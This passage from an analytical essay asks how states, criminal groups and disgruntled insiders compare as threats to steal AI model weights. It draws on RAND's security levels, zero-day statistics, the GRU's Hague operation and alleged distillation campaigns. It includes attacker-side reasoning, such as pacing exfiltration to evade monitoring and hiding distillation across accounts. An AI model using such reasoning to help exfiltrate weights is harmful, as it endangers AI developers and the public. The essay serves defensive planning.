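Montgomery said that by most estimates China has about ten times as many offensive cyber operators as the United States. But in February 2024 somebody posted hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a private company that hacked foreign targets for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. The files suggest that some of these operators are far from elite.

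SentinelOne, an American security company, found in the files that i-Soon's staff complained about low pay and that i-Soon competed for low-value contracts from many government agencies. It also concluded that i-Soon had apparently broken into the systems of at least 14 governments. In 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees, alleging that the company billed $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

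At those prices, one of i-Soon's break-ins would usually be an OC3 operation by budget, even though the customer was one of the world's most powerful states. A company targeted by such a contractor faces something closer to a criminal group than to the thousand-person team of OC5. But i-Soon's apparent successes also show that mediocre, badly paid hackers can get into many government systems, so China doesn't need its best people for every target.

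The leak illustrates a disadvantage of size, because a state that spreads its work across many contractors depends on all of them to keep its secrets. Nobody has publicly established who posted the files.

### Whether a weak average matters

A defender of the argument from state resources could accept all this and reply that a state needs only one excellent team. RAND ranks single operations, and a team of a thousand would be less than 2 per cent of the 61,000 staff GAO counted. If one person in a hundred had some rare skill, a workforce that size would include about 610 people with it, while a random group of ten would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including one. Criminal groups don't choose their members at random, so a small group may consist entirely of experts, but it can't cover as many specialities.

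There is some evidence for such a team. According to MilitarySpot, William Hartman, then Cyber Command's acting head, told lawmakers that retention was strong among the specialists who work inside foreign networks, analyse them or write code. The Pentagon, by contrast, said that its best people often left after one tour. Hartman had an interest in presenting his command favourably, but the two accounts may also describe different groups. Those who leave Cyber Command for the NSA also still work for the same government.

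However, Montgomery complained of a shortage at the top, and the reply depends on there being enough people there. The United States can probably still assemble a superb team for its most important operation, but it would find it much harder to provide one for each of the hundred standard operations that Nevo thinks a leading state can run in a year. Like the evidence about insiders, this supports the claim for OC5 better than for OC4.

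### Who exploits zero-days

Counts of exploited zero-days allow a rough comparison of states and other attackers. In Google's latest annual review, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023. SecurityWeek reports that Google linked 42 of the 90 to some type of attacker.

| Type of attacker | Confirmed | Likely | Total |
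|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial spyware vendors and their customers | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| State espionage groups | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Criminals seeking money | Not given separately | Not given separately | 9 |
| Unknown | – | – | 48 |

The vendors came ahead of state groups for the first time since Google began its count, but governments are among their customers. According to Security Boulevard's *Spyware Makers Topped Google’s List of Zero-Day Exploits for the First Time*, an earlier Google review traced half of government-linked exploits to such vendors. If all the vendors' customers in 2025 were states, states used 33 of the 42 attributed zero-days. These sales support the premise that money buys skill, because a state without good researchers can buy the vendors' work. They also mean that a small state can buy much of what a large one has.

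The gap of three zero-days between vendors and state groups is too small to show which is more skilled. Google couldn't attribute 48 of the zero-days, and attributing four of those to state groups would have reversed the order. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody detected or disclosed, which probably include some of the most skilled.

Two known biases make the state groups look weaker, compared with the vendors, than they are. State groups concentrated on routers and security devices, where defenders have few ways to detect an attack, and Charrier and colleagues think they probably counted too few flaws in such devices. The vendors concentrated on phones and browsers. Several phone attacks in 2025 used three or more flaws to reach a single goal, so one attack could add three or more to the count.

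State groups lead criminals by 15 to 9, a much smaller gap than the tenfold difference in budget between OC3 and OC4. In one of the criminal cases, attackers who claimed to belong to the extortion group CL0P exploited a flaw in Oracle's business software weeks before Oracle released a fix. A capable criminal group can evidently get hold of a zero-day in widely used software. These counts don't show whether the same group could get through several independent layers of defence, as RAND expects the top states to do.

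### North Korea and national wealth

In 2024 Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean state groups, the same number as to Chinese ones. In 2025 it attributed none to North Korea and at least ten to China. The counts change too much from year to year for a single year's count to be a good way to rank states. But if skill simply followed national wealth, a country as poor as North Korea would be unlikely to have matched China even once.

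Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *No shortcuts*, Nakayama's (2023) review of Smeets's book, lists North Korea with the United States, Russia, China and Iran among the few states that Smeets thinks actively conduct cyber operations. Many richer countries have cyber commands but aren't on the list. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. That is roughly two to four times what the country reportedly invested in its cyber programme in 2015, according to figures RAND collected.

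North Korea's success doesn't show that money is unimportant. Its hacking programme costs several hundred million dollars a year, which is a lot for all but the largest states, and takes up an unusually large share of its military budget. A defender of the ranking should therefore compare how much states spend on hacking, and how long they have done so, rather than how wealthy they are.

A state's priorities can also affect what its hackers are good at. Rudd told senators that North Korea concentrates on evading sanctions and stealing cryptocurrency to fund its weapons. Years of that work may have made its hackers better at robbing exchanges than the hackers of a richer state that has never tried. They would also appear more often in public records than the hackers of a state that spies quietly, because exchanges notice thefts.

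### Three kinds of patience

The patience often attributed to large states can mean lasting funding, staff who stay, or access gained before it was needed. Money provides these to different degrees.

Large states' greatest advantage is funding. A government can pay for an operation that produces nothing for years, while a criminal group has to live on what it steals. Even so, some criminal groups last a long time. Google linked FIN11, a group associated with the CL0P name, to zero-day attacks in four of the five years to 2025.

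Keeping staff is harder, as Cyber Command's experience shows. A hacker who spends a year learning a company's network takes much of that knowledge with them when the military moves them to another post. The Pentagon's reform would lengthen tours for this reason. Continuous operations can also exhaust people. *After reports on suicide deaths, Pentagon puts Cyber Command on notice* (Matishak, 2026) describes a memo in which Sutton wrote that cyber teams lack standard recovery periods. She sent it after several suicides at the command, though it is not known whether workload contributed to them.

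Access gained in advance depends most on when an attacker started. More staff speeds up some parts of an operation, such as searching a company's software for flaws, but other parts have to happen in sequence or at somebody else's pace. A developer can't test a tool before writing it, and a team may have to wait for a target to install software the team knows how to attack.

A calculation shows why this limits what money can do. Suppose an operation needs 600 person-months of work that staff can divide among themselves, plus nine months of steps that extra staff cannot shorten. A team of *n* people then needs 9 + 600/*n* months. The last column is for a standing programme that has already completed 500 of the person-months and six of the nine months.

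| Team size | Starting from nothing | After early preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 months | 13 months |
| 100 | 15 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 9.6 months | 3.1 months |

Expanding an unprepared team from 10 people to 100 saves 54 months, but expanding it from 100 to 1,000 saves only about five more, and no unprepared team can finish in less than nine months. A prepared team of 100 is more than twice as fast as an unprepared team of 1,000, and a prepared team of 10 finishes before an unprepared team of 100. A well-funded state that decides to act today can therefore be slower than a smaller attacker that began years ago, and an employee who already has access does not need to wait.

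Standing programmes deal with this by preparing before they have a particular operation in mind. Smeets reports that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, keeps a database of computers belonging to engineers and administrators who run networks around the world. If the agency later wants to enter one of those networks, it already knows whose machine to attack. According to Charrier and colleagues, suspected Chinese spies also targeted technology companies' designs in 2025, potentially including source code. If they obtained the source code of widely used products, they could search it for new flaws for years.

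Advance preparation is probably the strongest part of the case for ranking large states higher, because few other attackers have the resources to collect access they may never use. But it helps only if it covers the right target. A database of telecommunications engineers is of little help against an AI company whose staff aren't in it, and a state that became interested in AI companies only recently may be less prepared to attack them than its general record suggests.

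### Preparing to steal a model that doesn't exist yet

AI companies replace their leading models within months, so long preparation is useful mainly when it gives a state a lasting position in a company's network or among its staff that lets it steal each new model. But the state may lose that position before it can use it, for example because the company rebuilds its servers or a recruit changes jobs. If the chance of losing it is 5 per cent each month, the state has about a 54 per cent chance of keeping it for a year and a 29 per cent chance of keeping it for two. A fast-growing company that often reorganises its systems could therefore be a hard target for a patient attacker.

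A large budget does help here, because a state can prepare several positions at once. With three independent positions, the chance that at least one survives for two years rises to about 65 per cent. The state could also spread them across several companies in case a different company takes the lead. A criminal group with a million dollars would struggle to maintain even one position for two years without any income from it.

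Whether the investment is worthwhile depends on what the state wants. A state that hopes to keep up with its rivals needs recent models, so repeated access would be very valuable to it. A state that wants a dangerous capability may be content with an older model, so it can wait.

### AI systems as a source of skill

AI systems may reduce the advantage that states get from skilled staff. Charrier and colleagues expect attackers to use these systems to find flaws and write exploits faster, though they expect defenders to benefit too. States may keep some of their advantage because they can run more copies of an AI model than most attackers and are more likely to obtain one without safeguards against misuse. But if capable models without safeguards become widely available, the aggrieved researcher with permission to read the weights could gain more than a state. A model could supply the hacking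 skill the researcher lacks, while the state would still have to find a way in.

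## Risk aversion and opportunity costs

A state may have the hackers, tools and patience to steal from an AI company and still decide not to. It may fear the consequences of being caught, such as sanctions, expelled diplomats or escalating retaliation. It may also be deterred by the opportunity cost, which is the value of what the same people and tools could achieve elsewhere. Either reason can be enough by itself. For example, a state confident of staying hidden may still leave an AI company alone because its best team is busy inside a rival navy's networks.

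A simple rule combines the two. Let *V* be the value of the weights to the state and *p* the chance of stealing them. Let *C* be the direct cost of the operation, *q* the chance of exposure, *H* the harm that exposure would do, and *O* the value of the best alternative use of the team. The operation is worthwhile if

*pV* > *C* + *qH* + *O*.

Suppose *V* is 100, *p* is 50 per cent, *C* is 10, *q* is 30 per cent, *H* is 60 and *O* is 15 (all invented). The expected gain is 50 and the total cost is 43, so the state goes ahead. If the harm from exposure were 90 instead of 60, the total cost would be 52 and the state would hold back. It would also hold back if *H* stayed at 60 but a better use for the team raised *O* to 25. The state's capability is the same in all three cases, because the team's chance of success is always 50 per cent.

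A company that wants to be safe from anything a state could do should ignore the state's reluctance to attack, because a government can change its mind in a day, while the company might need years to build the defences it would then need. But a company with a limited budget has to decide which attacks to prepare for first, so it needs to know which ones are likely. It can also influence the state's decision to attack, because better monitoring raises the chance of exposure even where it doesn't stop the theft. RAND's feasibility scores combine willingness with ability, so a company can't use them to assess the two separately.

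### US approval rules since 2012

The United States is the best-documented case of a state changing how readily it uses its hackers. In October 2012 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, a secret order that Edward Snowden leaked the next year. It required several agencies to review proposed cyber operations, and the president to approve any that seemed likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. Critics complained that one agency's objection could hold up an operation for months.

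In August 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The government has not published its full text, but according to press accounts it lets the defence secretary approve many operations with less consultation and without going to the president. Within months, Cyber Command reportedly cut off the internet access of a Russian online propaganda company during the US midterm elections. The Biden administration later reviewed the memorandum and reportedly kept most of the delegated authority.

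A further memorandum, signed on 12 August 2026, extends permission to vetted private companies, which may now act against criminal groups abroad under government control, according to Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026). Two directors, one chosen by the attorney general and one by the homeland security secretary, must approve each operation in writing. They can't approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to count as a use of force under international law. A firm must also put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. Coker's *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) reports that the decision drew warnings about escalation and about blaming the wrong attacker.

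In 14 years the power to approve some operations has moved from the president to a cabinet member, and then, for criminal targets, to two appointed directors. Under the 2012 rules, an observer who judged American capability by the number of operations would probably have underestimated it. The change in rules can't fully explain any later increase in operations, though, because the military was still building its main cyber force until 2018.

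These rules are better evidence about sabotage than about theft. The 2012 directive mostly covered operations that disrupt, damage or manipulate computers, and left existing procedures for collecting intelligence in place. Copying a model's weights is a form of collection, so a rule like this might hardly delay it, even if it delayed an attack on a power station for months. Private firms under the 2026 memorandum have less freedom, since they need written approval even to enter a system and gather information. The states most likely to steal from American companies have their own rules, which are mostly secret.

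### The Russian team in The Hague

When Russia tried to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), it accepted a risk that a more cautious state might have refused. In April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, parked a hire car beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in the boot that could intercept logins on its wireless network. At the time the OPCW was analysing the nerve agent that had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia for the poisoning. Dutch military intelligence interrupted the operation on 13 April and put the four men on a plane to Moscow. Russia later described their visit as routine.

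American prosecutors, who charged the four that October, alleged that the GRU sent such teams when remote hacking had failed or had produced only accounts with too little access. Being near the target therefore improved the chance of success, but it also put officers where the Dutch could catch them. The method had apparently worked in Lausanne in 2016, when, according to the indictment, two of the four used a hotel's wireless network to get into a Canadian anti-doping official's laptop. The Hague operation is well known because it failed, so it can't show how often such trips succeed.

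The four men travelled on diplomatic passports, and the Dutch expelled them instead of putting them on trial. A criminal gang caught with the same equipment would probably have gone to prison. One of them reportedly went on to lead another GRU hacking unit. A state can therefore greatly reduce the consequences of capture for its own staff, which gives it an advantage over weaker attackers and may make it bolder.

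The failure did more harm to the GRU itself. The Dutch kept the team's equipment, which held traces of earlier trips, and published the men's names and photographs. Investigators at Bellingcat, a group that works from public and leaked records, then found 305 people who had registered cars at the same GRU address as one of the officers. A single failed operation may thus have helped expose hundreds of colleagues who had no part in it. A lone thief has no colleagues to expose, so this kind of harm grows with the size of the organisation.

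### Speed, intensity and control

A government that accepts the risk of exposure still has to manage it. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer argues that covert cyber operations have to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed depends on the time from the start of an operation to its effect. Intensity depends on how badly the operation affects each target and how many targets it affects. Control means the attacker's hold over the system it has entered and over the effects it causes there.

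The trade-off arises because these operations depend on secrecy and on systems designed by others. The attackers have to find a flaw, exploit it unnoticed, take control of the system, and keep control until they get the effect they want. If they hurry, they have less time to study the system and are more likely to make a mistake that gives them away. If they affect more systems, more victims might notice. Greater control takes more preparation and often means limiting the effects. Maschmeyer concludes that attackers can maximise at most two of speed, intensity of effect and control.

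Maschmeyer tested the theory on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, using interviews in Ukraine, leaked Russian documents and forensic reports on five major disruptive operations. He chose this conflict because a leading cyber power was attacking a much weaker country over many years, so weak constraints would have been hard to detect there. He found that the constraints limited what Russia achieved. Healey (2022) objected that judging cyber operations to be of limited use ignores several key factors. In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) maintained that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

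Some of the slowness may come from organisation instead of secrecy. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, US Cyber Command puts control and intensity ahead of speed because it inherited the NSA's patient way of working. Operations that could help in a crisis within hours take weeks or months. The magazine suggests, among other remedies, letting lower levels of command approve them. If this is right, a government could gain some speed without giving up much else.

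The trilemma also doesn't put states below weaker attackers. Maschmeyer claims that improving one variable tends to worsen the others when all else is equal, and all else isn't equal between a state and a criminal gang. A state with more staff might both be faster than the gang and have more control. The trilemma does count against the idea that a state can have whatever it wants, since even the best-equipped attacker has to give something up.

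### Does the trade-off apply to theft?

Maschmeyer studied only operations that manipulate, disrupt or damage computers, not those that only collect information. Each of his variables has a counterpart in the theft of weights, but not always an equally important one.

| Variable | In sabotage | In the theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time until the damage occurs | Time until the copy is complete |
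| Intensity | Severity of the damage and number of systems affected | Amount of data copied |
| Control | Staying hidden and causing only the intended damage | Staying hidden |

Control is easier for a thief than for a saboteur because copying a file needn't break anything. A thief doesn't have to predict how a machine will react to sabotage, as Stuxnet's makers did, which mostly removes a large source of failure.

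Speed and secrecy still conflict. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. A thief could copy out 200 gigabytes a day for ten days, or 20 gigabytes a day for a hundred. If the daily chance of discovery is 5 per cent with the fast method and 0.2 per cent with the slow one, the thief finishes unnoticed 60 per cent of the time with the fast method and 82 per cent with the slow one. But if the slow method has a 1 per cent daily chance of discovery, it succeeds only 37 per cent of the time, and the fast method is better. Slowing down helps only if it lowers the chance of discovery per gigabyte, which it does when the company looks only for sudden large transfers but not when it tracks the total data leaving its servers.

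Discovery also has different consequences for a thief. Maschmeyer writes that discovery typically means the operation fails, because the victim can delete the malicious software and fix the flaw. In his summary of the theory for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, he adds that the operation must stay hidden at least until it has produced its effect. For a thief, that effect is a complete copy of the model, which the company cannot take back. A thief who also wants each new model has to stay hidden for much longer.

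The trilemma therefore applies to theft in a weaker form, and how weak depends on who the thief is. An outside team has to break in and take control of a system before it can copy anything. An employee with permission to read the weights can skip both steps and mainly has to get the copy out. Maschmeyer notes that hackers can't use force to overrule a program's logic when their method fails, while a spy can blackmail somebody or force open a door. Unlike ordinary hackers, a state can switch to spies, as the GRU did when it sent officers to The Hague, but it has to accept more risk.

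### What a top-priority operation displaces

Even the best-equipped states can't assign their best team to every target. In the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only "the handful of operations most prioritized" by the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that even the most advanced states rarely carry out OC5 operations.

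The two figures aren't quite comparable. The first is an estimate of how many operations a state can run. The second follows partly from the definition, since only a few operations can be the highest-priority ones, however many hackers a state employs. It still makes sense that there are few such operations, because each is so large.

Suppose an OC5 operation reaches its limits of 1,000 people and $1 billion over three years. Its 3,000 person-years of work could staff 30 OC4 operations, and its budget could fund 100. That is ten OC4 operations a year by staff, or about 33 by money. A state that normally runs 100 a year would give up between a tenth and a third of them for a single top-priority target. The loss may be greater, since the scarcest specialists would probably all be on the large team.

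A state weighs an AI company against all the other targets it cares about. If the state can run five OC5 operations and the company is sixth on its list, the company faces an OC4 operation, even though the state is capable of a much stronger one. The company's rank may change for reasons unrelated to AI. A war could push it down the list by making enemy missile plans more urgent, and the end of the war could move it back up. Because the company can't see the list, it has good reason not to assume it ranks too low for an OC5 operation.

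### How using a zero-day can expose it

A zero-day has an opportunity cost too, because each use puts future uses at risk. The attacker has to run code or send data to trigger the flaw, which may crash a program or leave traces in memory, log files or network traffic. If the target's security staff notice, they can work out which flaw the attacker used and report it to the vendor, who can fix it for every customer. Other organisations can search their own records for the same traces, so one discovery may reveal operations against several victims.

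The expected cost of using a tool depends on how closely the target monitors its systems. If a tool would cost $500,000 to replace, the figure RAND used in its browser example, and each use has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, the tool lasts for 50 uses on average and each use costs $10,000 in expected replacement. Against a well-monitored company where the chance is 20 per cent, the tool would last for only five uses on average, at $100,000 each. The attacker also has to count the other operations that would lose access if the tool were exposed.

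A company can make an attack less attractive through good monitoring, even if it detects the attack too late to prevent the theft. The effect is probably modest for the most capable states. RAND notes that most advanced attackers remain in a system for years before being discovered, which suggests that the chance of exposure is often low. A $100,000 tool also takes up only a hundredth of an OC4 operation's budget, so its price alone would rarely stop a state, though it might well stop a criminal group that owns only one such tool.

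### Copying a model through its outputs

Opportunity cost also depends on whether there is a cheaper way to get a similar result. Distillation may be one, since it needs only a model's answers. In September 2026, three US agencies issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024.

Most of the companies' methods didn't require breaking into anything. According to the advisory, quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), they spread their requests over several providers so that none would see the whole pattern. Help Net Security reports that they also bought access through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations" and divided the work among pools of premium accounts.

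The agencies allege that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that awareness is a weaker claim than direction, and that the agencies called even awareness only likely. The advisory is therefore not evidence that the Chinese state ordered or carried out the copying. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

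If the allegations are right, the copying was quite valuable. The agencies said it had narrowed the gap with American models and reduced research and computing costs, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government. They also argued that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. But Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, cautions that outsiders can't easily measure how much capability a distillation campaign adds.

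The companies have also faced few consequences from exposure so far. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the US government has considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would bar them from obtaining American technology without a licence. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), Uren doubted that the government's earlier plan to counter distillation would frighten them. Stealing weights would be more clearly a crime and might bring a much harsher response.

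The rule above should count only the value that the weights would add to what distillation already provides. If distillation provides 30 of the 100 units of value, stealing the weights adds only 70. At a 50 per cent chance of success, the expected gain falls to 35, which is less than the cost of 43, so the state does not try to steal them. This is plausible for a lagging company that mainly wants a cheap and competent product.

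However, distillation is only a partial substitute for stealing a model's weights, which would give the thief the whole model at once. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, concluded that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

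Distillation also works only on models the copier can query. A company may keep its best model for internal use or offer it to a few trusted customers, and a state that wants that model has to steal it. The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts and to alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. If that works, copiers will get less from distillation, so a company that blocks it should expect somewhat more interest in stealing its weights.

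### When the target is valuable enough

Defenders of the argument from state resources can accept these limits but argue that they weaken as the target becomes more valuable. A government that badly wants a model can give it priority, reassign its best people and accept risks it would refuse for a less valuable target. Stuxnet's makers spent years on Natanz, and the GRU sent officers to The Hague while the OPCW was examining a poisoning that embarrassed Russia. Approval rules also won't stop an operation that the president wants.

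The same invented figures show how strong this reply is. Direct cost and opportunity cost add up to 25 in every row, and the state always has a 50 per cent chance of success.

| Situation | Value added by the weights | Expected gain | Expected harm from exposure | Gain minus all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 100 | 50 | 18 | 7 |
| Distillation provides 30 | 70 | 35 | 18 | −8 |
| Weights worth 300, distillation provides 30 | 270 | 135 | 18 | 92 |
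| The same, with three times the harm from exposure | 270 | 135 | 54 | 56 |

The last row matters because exposure may become more harmful as the target becomes more valuable. A country that regarded a model as vital to its security might treat its theft almost as an attack. Even then, the operation is far more attractive than in the first row. The harm from exposure would have to be more than six times its original level before the attacking state held back.

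In a 2022 reply to Healey, Maschmeyer expects operations to become less effective as their goals become more important and urgent, which the table doesn't take into account. For the theft of weights, urgency is probably the larger problem, because a state that must have a model within weeks can't prepare carefully, while a state without a deadline can take its time even if the model is important to it. If haste cut the chance of success from 50 to 20 per cent and raised the chance of exposure from 30 to 60 per cent, the expected gain in the last row would fall to 54, well below the total cost of 133.

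The reply therefore works for a target that a state values highly and has time to pursue patiently. But it makes an attacker's rank depend on the target as well as on resources. The same state might send an OC5 team to the company with the leading model, an OC4 team to its closest rival, and a cheap contractor to a company whose model is a year behind. Against that last company, a crime syndicate with a million dollars to spend may be a stronger attacker than the state.

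This is compatible with RAND's scale, which classifies operations rather than the states behind them. It is less compatible with the claim that a large state's wealth determines its rank. The aggrieved researcher has only one target and gives it top priority from the start.

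## Whether security levels need attackers to be ranked

A company can rank its defences even if nobody can rank attackers, because one set of defences can contain another. RAND's security levels are cumulative. SL3 includes measures against insiders, so a company at SL4 has them too, whether or not a state operation dominates an insider.

Let *D*(*n*) be the set of measures a company needs against attackers in category *n*. Security level *n* is then the union of these sets, meaning everything that appears in at least one of them:

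*D*(1) ∪ *D*(2) ∪ … ∪ *D*(*n*).

Each security level includes all the measures from the level below it, whether or not the attackers can be ranked. Suppose a researcher can copy files but can't exploit zero-days, while a state team can exploit zero-days but lacks the researcher's access. An interface that prevents copying would stop the researcher, and extra layers of defence would stop the state team. If SL4 contained only the measures against the state team, the researcher could still take the weights, but SL4 includes both sets of measures. A company relies on a ranking of attackers only if it skips the lower levels' measures and assumes that whatever stops a state will stop everyone else.

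RAND also asks for stricter versions of some measures as the levels rise. One is zero trust, which means checking every access request, even from inside the network. RAND borrows four stages of zero trust from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency: "traditional" for SL1, "initial" for SL2, "advanced" for SL3 and "optimal" for SL4. The stages describe an organisation's progress, so a company can use them without comparing attackers.

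A union can still miss attackers who work together. Requiring two people's approval might stop a lone researcher, and isolating the network might stop hackers. But a state that recruits the researcher and steals a colleague's login could get past the approval rule. RAND tried to allow for such cases by considering how measures interact and requiring several independent layers of security. It also warns that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak defences against another, so a company can't offset a poor insider-threat programme with an excellent firewall.

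### RAND's reasons for using tiers

RAND wanted companies and policymakers to mean the same thing when they talk about strong security. It notes that general frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US standards agency NIST, have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND considers this reasonable when an organisation is responsible only for its own economic well-being. But organisations deciding separately can reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop the same attacker, and the theft of a dangerous model could harm people who had no say in how the company protected it.

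Tiers also let security requirements grow with a model's risk. Several AI companies had already promised stricter protection for more capable models, but RAND found in 2024 that their policies lacked concrete plans for security measures. RAND offered the levels as a rough blueprint. For this purpose, SL4 has to protect a model better than SL3 does, but not every attacker in OC4 has to be able to do everything that attackers in OC3 can.

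RAND's treatment of OC3 shows how little the security levels depend on attackers' relative strength. RAND put insiders and crime syndicates together in this category because defending against them costs a similar amount. The measures against the two overlap only in part, so SL3 includes both sets.

Suppose stopping insiders costs $5 million, stopping syndicates costs $6 million, and $3 million of each sum pays for the same measures. A company at SL3 then pays $8 million for protection against both. Costs can always be compared, even when two attackers have different strengths and may be impossible to rank. If RAND had sorted all its attackers by the cost of stopping them, it would have had a single scale without any claim about dominance. But a company worried only about syndicates pays $2 million more than it needs to, and one worried only about insiders pays $3 million more.

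### When measures against insiders begin

The order of attackers does not change what SL4 contains, but it affects how soon a company gets each measure. RAND introduces a defence against an attack at the lowest level whose matching attacker category scored above 1 for that attack. For example, OC3 scored 1 for putting pressure on a company through investments and similar means, while OC4 scored 3, so investor vetting first appears at SL4. OC2 scored 1 for bribing an employee and OC3 scored 4, so RAND's insider threat programme begins at SL3.

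RAND applied the rule flexibly, adjusting the levels through repeated consultations with experts. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The rule has two weaknesses. A score of 1 covers any chance of success up to 20 per cent, so a company at SL2 may lack a defence against an attack that would work one time in six. The rule also depends on where RAND put each attacker. If RAND had ranked attackers by money alone, an insider with no budget would be near the bottom, and measures against insiders would begin at SL1 or SL2. Because RAND put insiders in OC3, these measures begin only at SL3, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

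Moving insiders down a category would add a full insider programme to SL2, which consists mostly of fundamentals and current best practice. That would make SL2 much more expensive, and fewer companies might reach it. RAND's choice is defensible if most companies at SL2 will soon move on to SL3, but a company that stays at SL2 for years will remain exposed to its own staff.

### A company at SL2 with a disgruntled researcher

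A hypothetical company has completed SL2, and no state is interested in it. One of its researchers has a grievance and permission to read the weights. The table lists some of RAND's measures and their likely effect on this researcher.

| Level | Measure | Likely effect on the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Hardware keys for access to sensitive systems | Almost none, because the researcher has a key |
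| SL2 | Logs of all sensitive interactions | May identify the thief, but perhaps only after the theft |
| SL3 | Software interface that makes the weights harder to copy | Removes the easiest method |
| SL3 | Approval by several people for sensitive access | Forces the researcher to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague |
| SL3 | Continuous monitoring for unusual activity | May reveal the copying while it is under way |
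| SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Makes copying all the weights very slow |

The company decides to move to SL3. The 262 controls in RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) should take six to 12 months to introduce step by step, so the company has to choose where to start. Suppose, using invented figures, that the monthly chance of theft by the researcher is 1 per cent and by outside criminals 0.3 per cent, and that the relevant controls would cut either risk by 90 per cent. Suppose also that the company needs three months to introduce the controls against one of the two attackers, and a year to complete the level.

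| Plan | Monthly risk, months 1–3 | Monthly risk, months 4–12 | Chance of theft in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All controls take effect together after a year | 1.3% | 1.3% | 15% |
| Controls against outsiders first | 1.3% | 1.03% | 12% |
| Controls against insiders first | 1.3% | 0.4% | 7% |

Starting with the insider controls halves the first year's risk compared with waiting for the whole level. From the second year, all three plans give the same protection, but a thief who copied the weights in month eight still has them. The top row is an extreme case, since a real company would introduce controls gradually. If it did so in no particular order, its risk would probably fall between the highest and lowest figures.

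The insider controls are also a good place to start if the company has misjudged who might attack it. RAND notes that they reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as employees or take over employees' devices. If a state became interested, the controls would make the researcher harder for it to use. The company would gain little by starting instead with a higher level's defences against sophisticated hackers, because the researcher doesn't need to hack anything.

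This order is consistent with RAND's advice, which is generally that organisations should complete mature versions of one level's controls before investing in the next. The company in the example has completed SL2, so it can introduce SL3's controls in any order. The advice is harder to follow for a company that is halfway through SL2 and already has a disgruntled researcher. RAND allows an exception when a company has to reach several levels within a few years, but only for measures that take a long time to introduce. It makes no similar exception for a threat already inside the company.

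However, a company has a practical reason to finish some of SL2 first. It can't control access to the weights if copies sit on laptops and forgotten servers. SL2 includes keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, which RAND calls a prerequisite for many other controls. A sensible compromise would be to do that first, then add the insider controls, and leave the less urgent parts of SL2 until later.

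Some defences work against any thief. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets only one gigabyte a day leave the servers, a full copy takes more than five years, whether the thief is a researcher or a foreign agency. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. If the supporters are right, a company could introduce the limits early without deciding which attacker is stronger.

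### What recent standards and policies specify

Documents published since RAND's first report differ in whether they name a level of security, the attackers to stop, or both.

| Document | Level or tier | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 framework | SL3 | Organised cybercrime and insiders |
| Draft SL5 standard | SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable institutions, which may use insiders |
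| EU code of practice | Tiers for the risk from a model | The company specifies them and must include insiders |
| Google's policy | "Security Level 2+" for misuse | Insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states |

RAND adapted the controls in its 2026 framework for SL3 from NIST's standard catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. The controls address 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. This is close to the 29 kinds for which OC3 scored above 1 in 2024, which suggests that RAND's approach is much the same. The framework names both of OC3's main attackers, so readers don't need to know how RAND ranks them to see that SL3 covers insiders.

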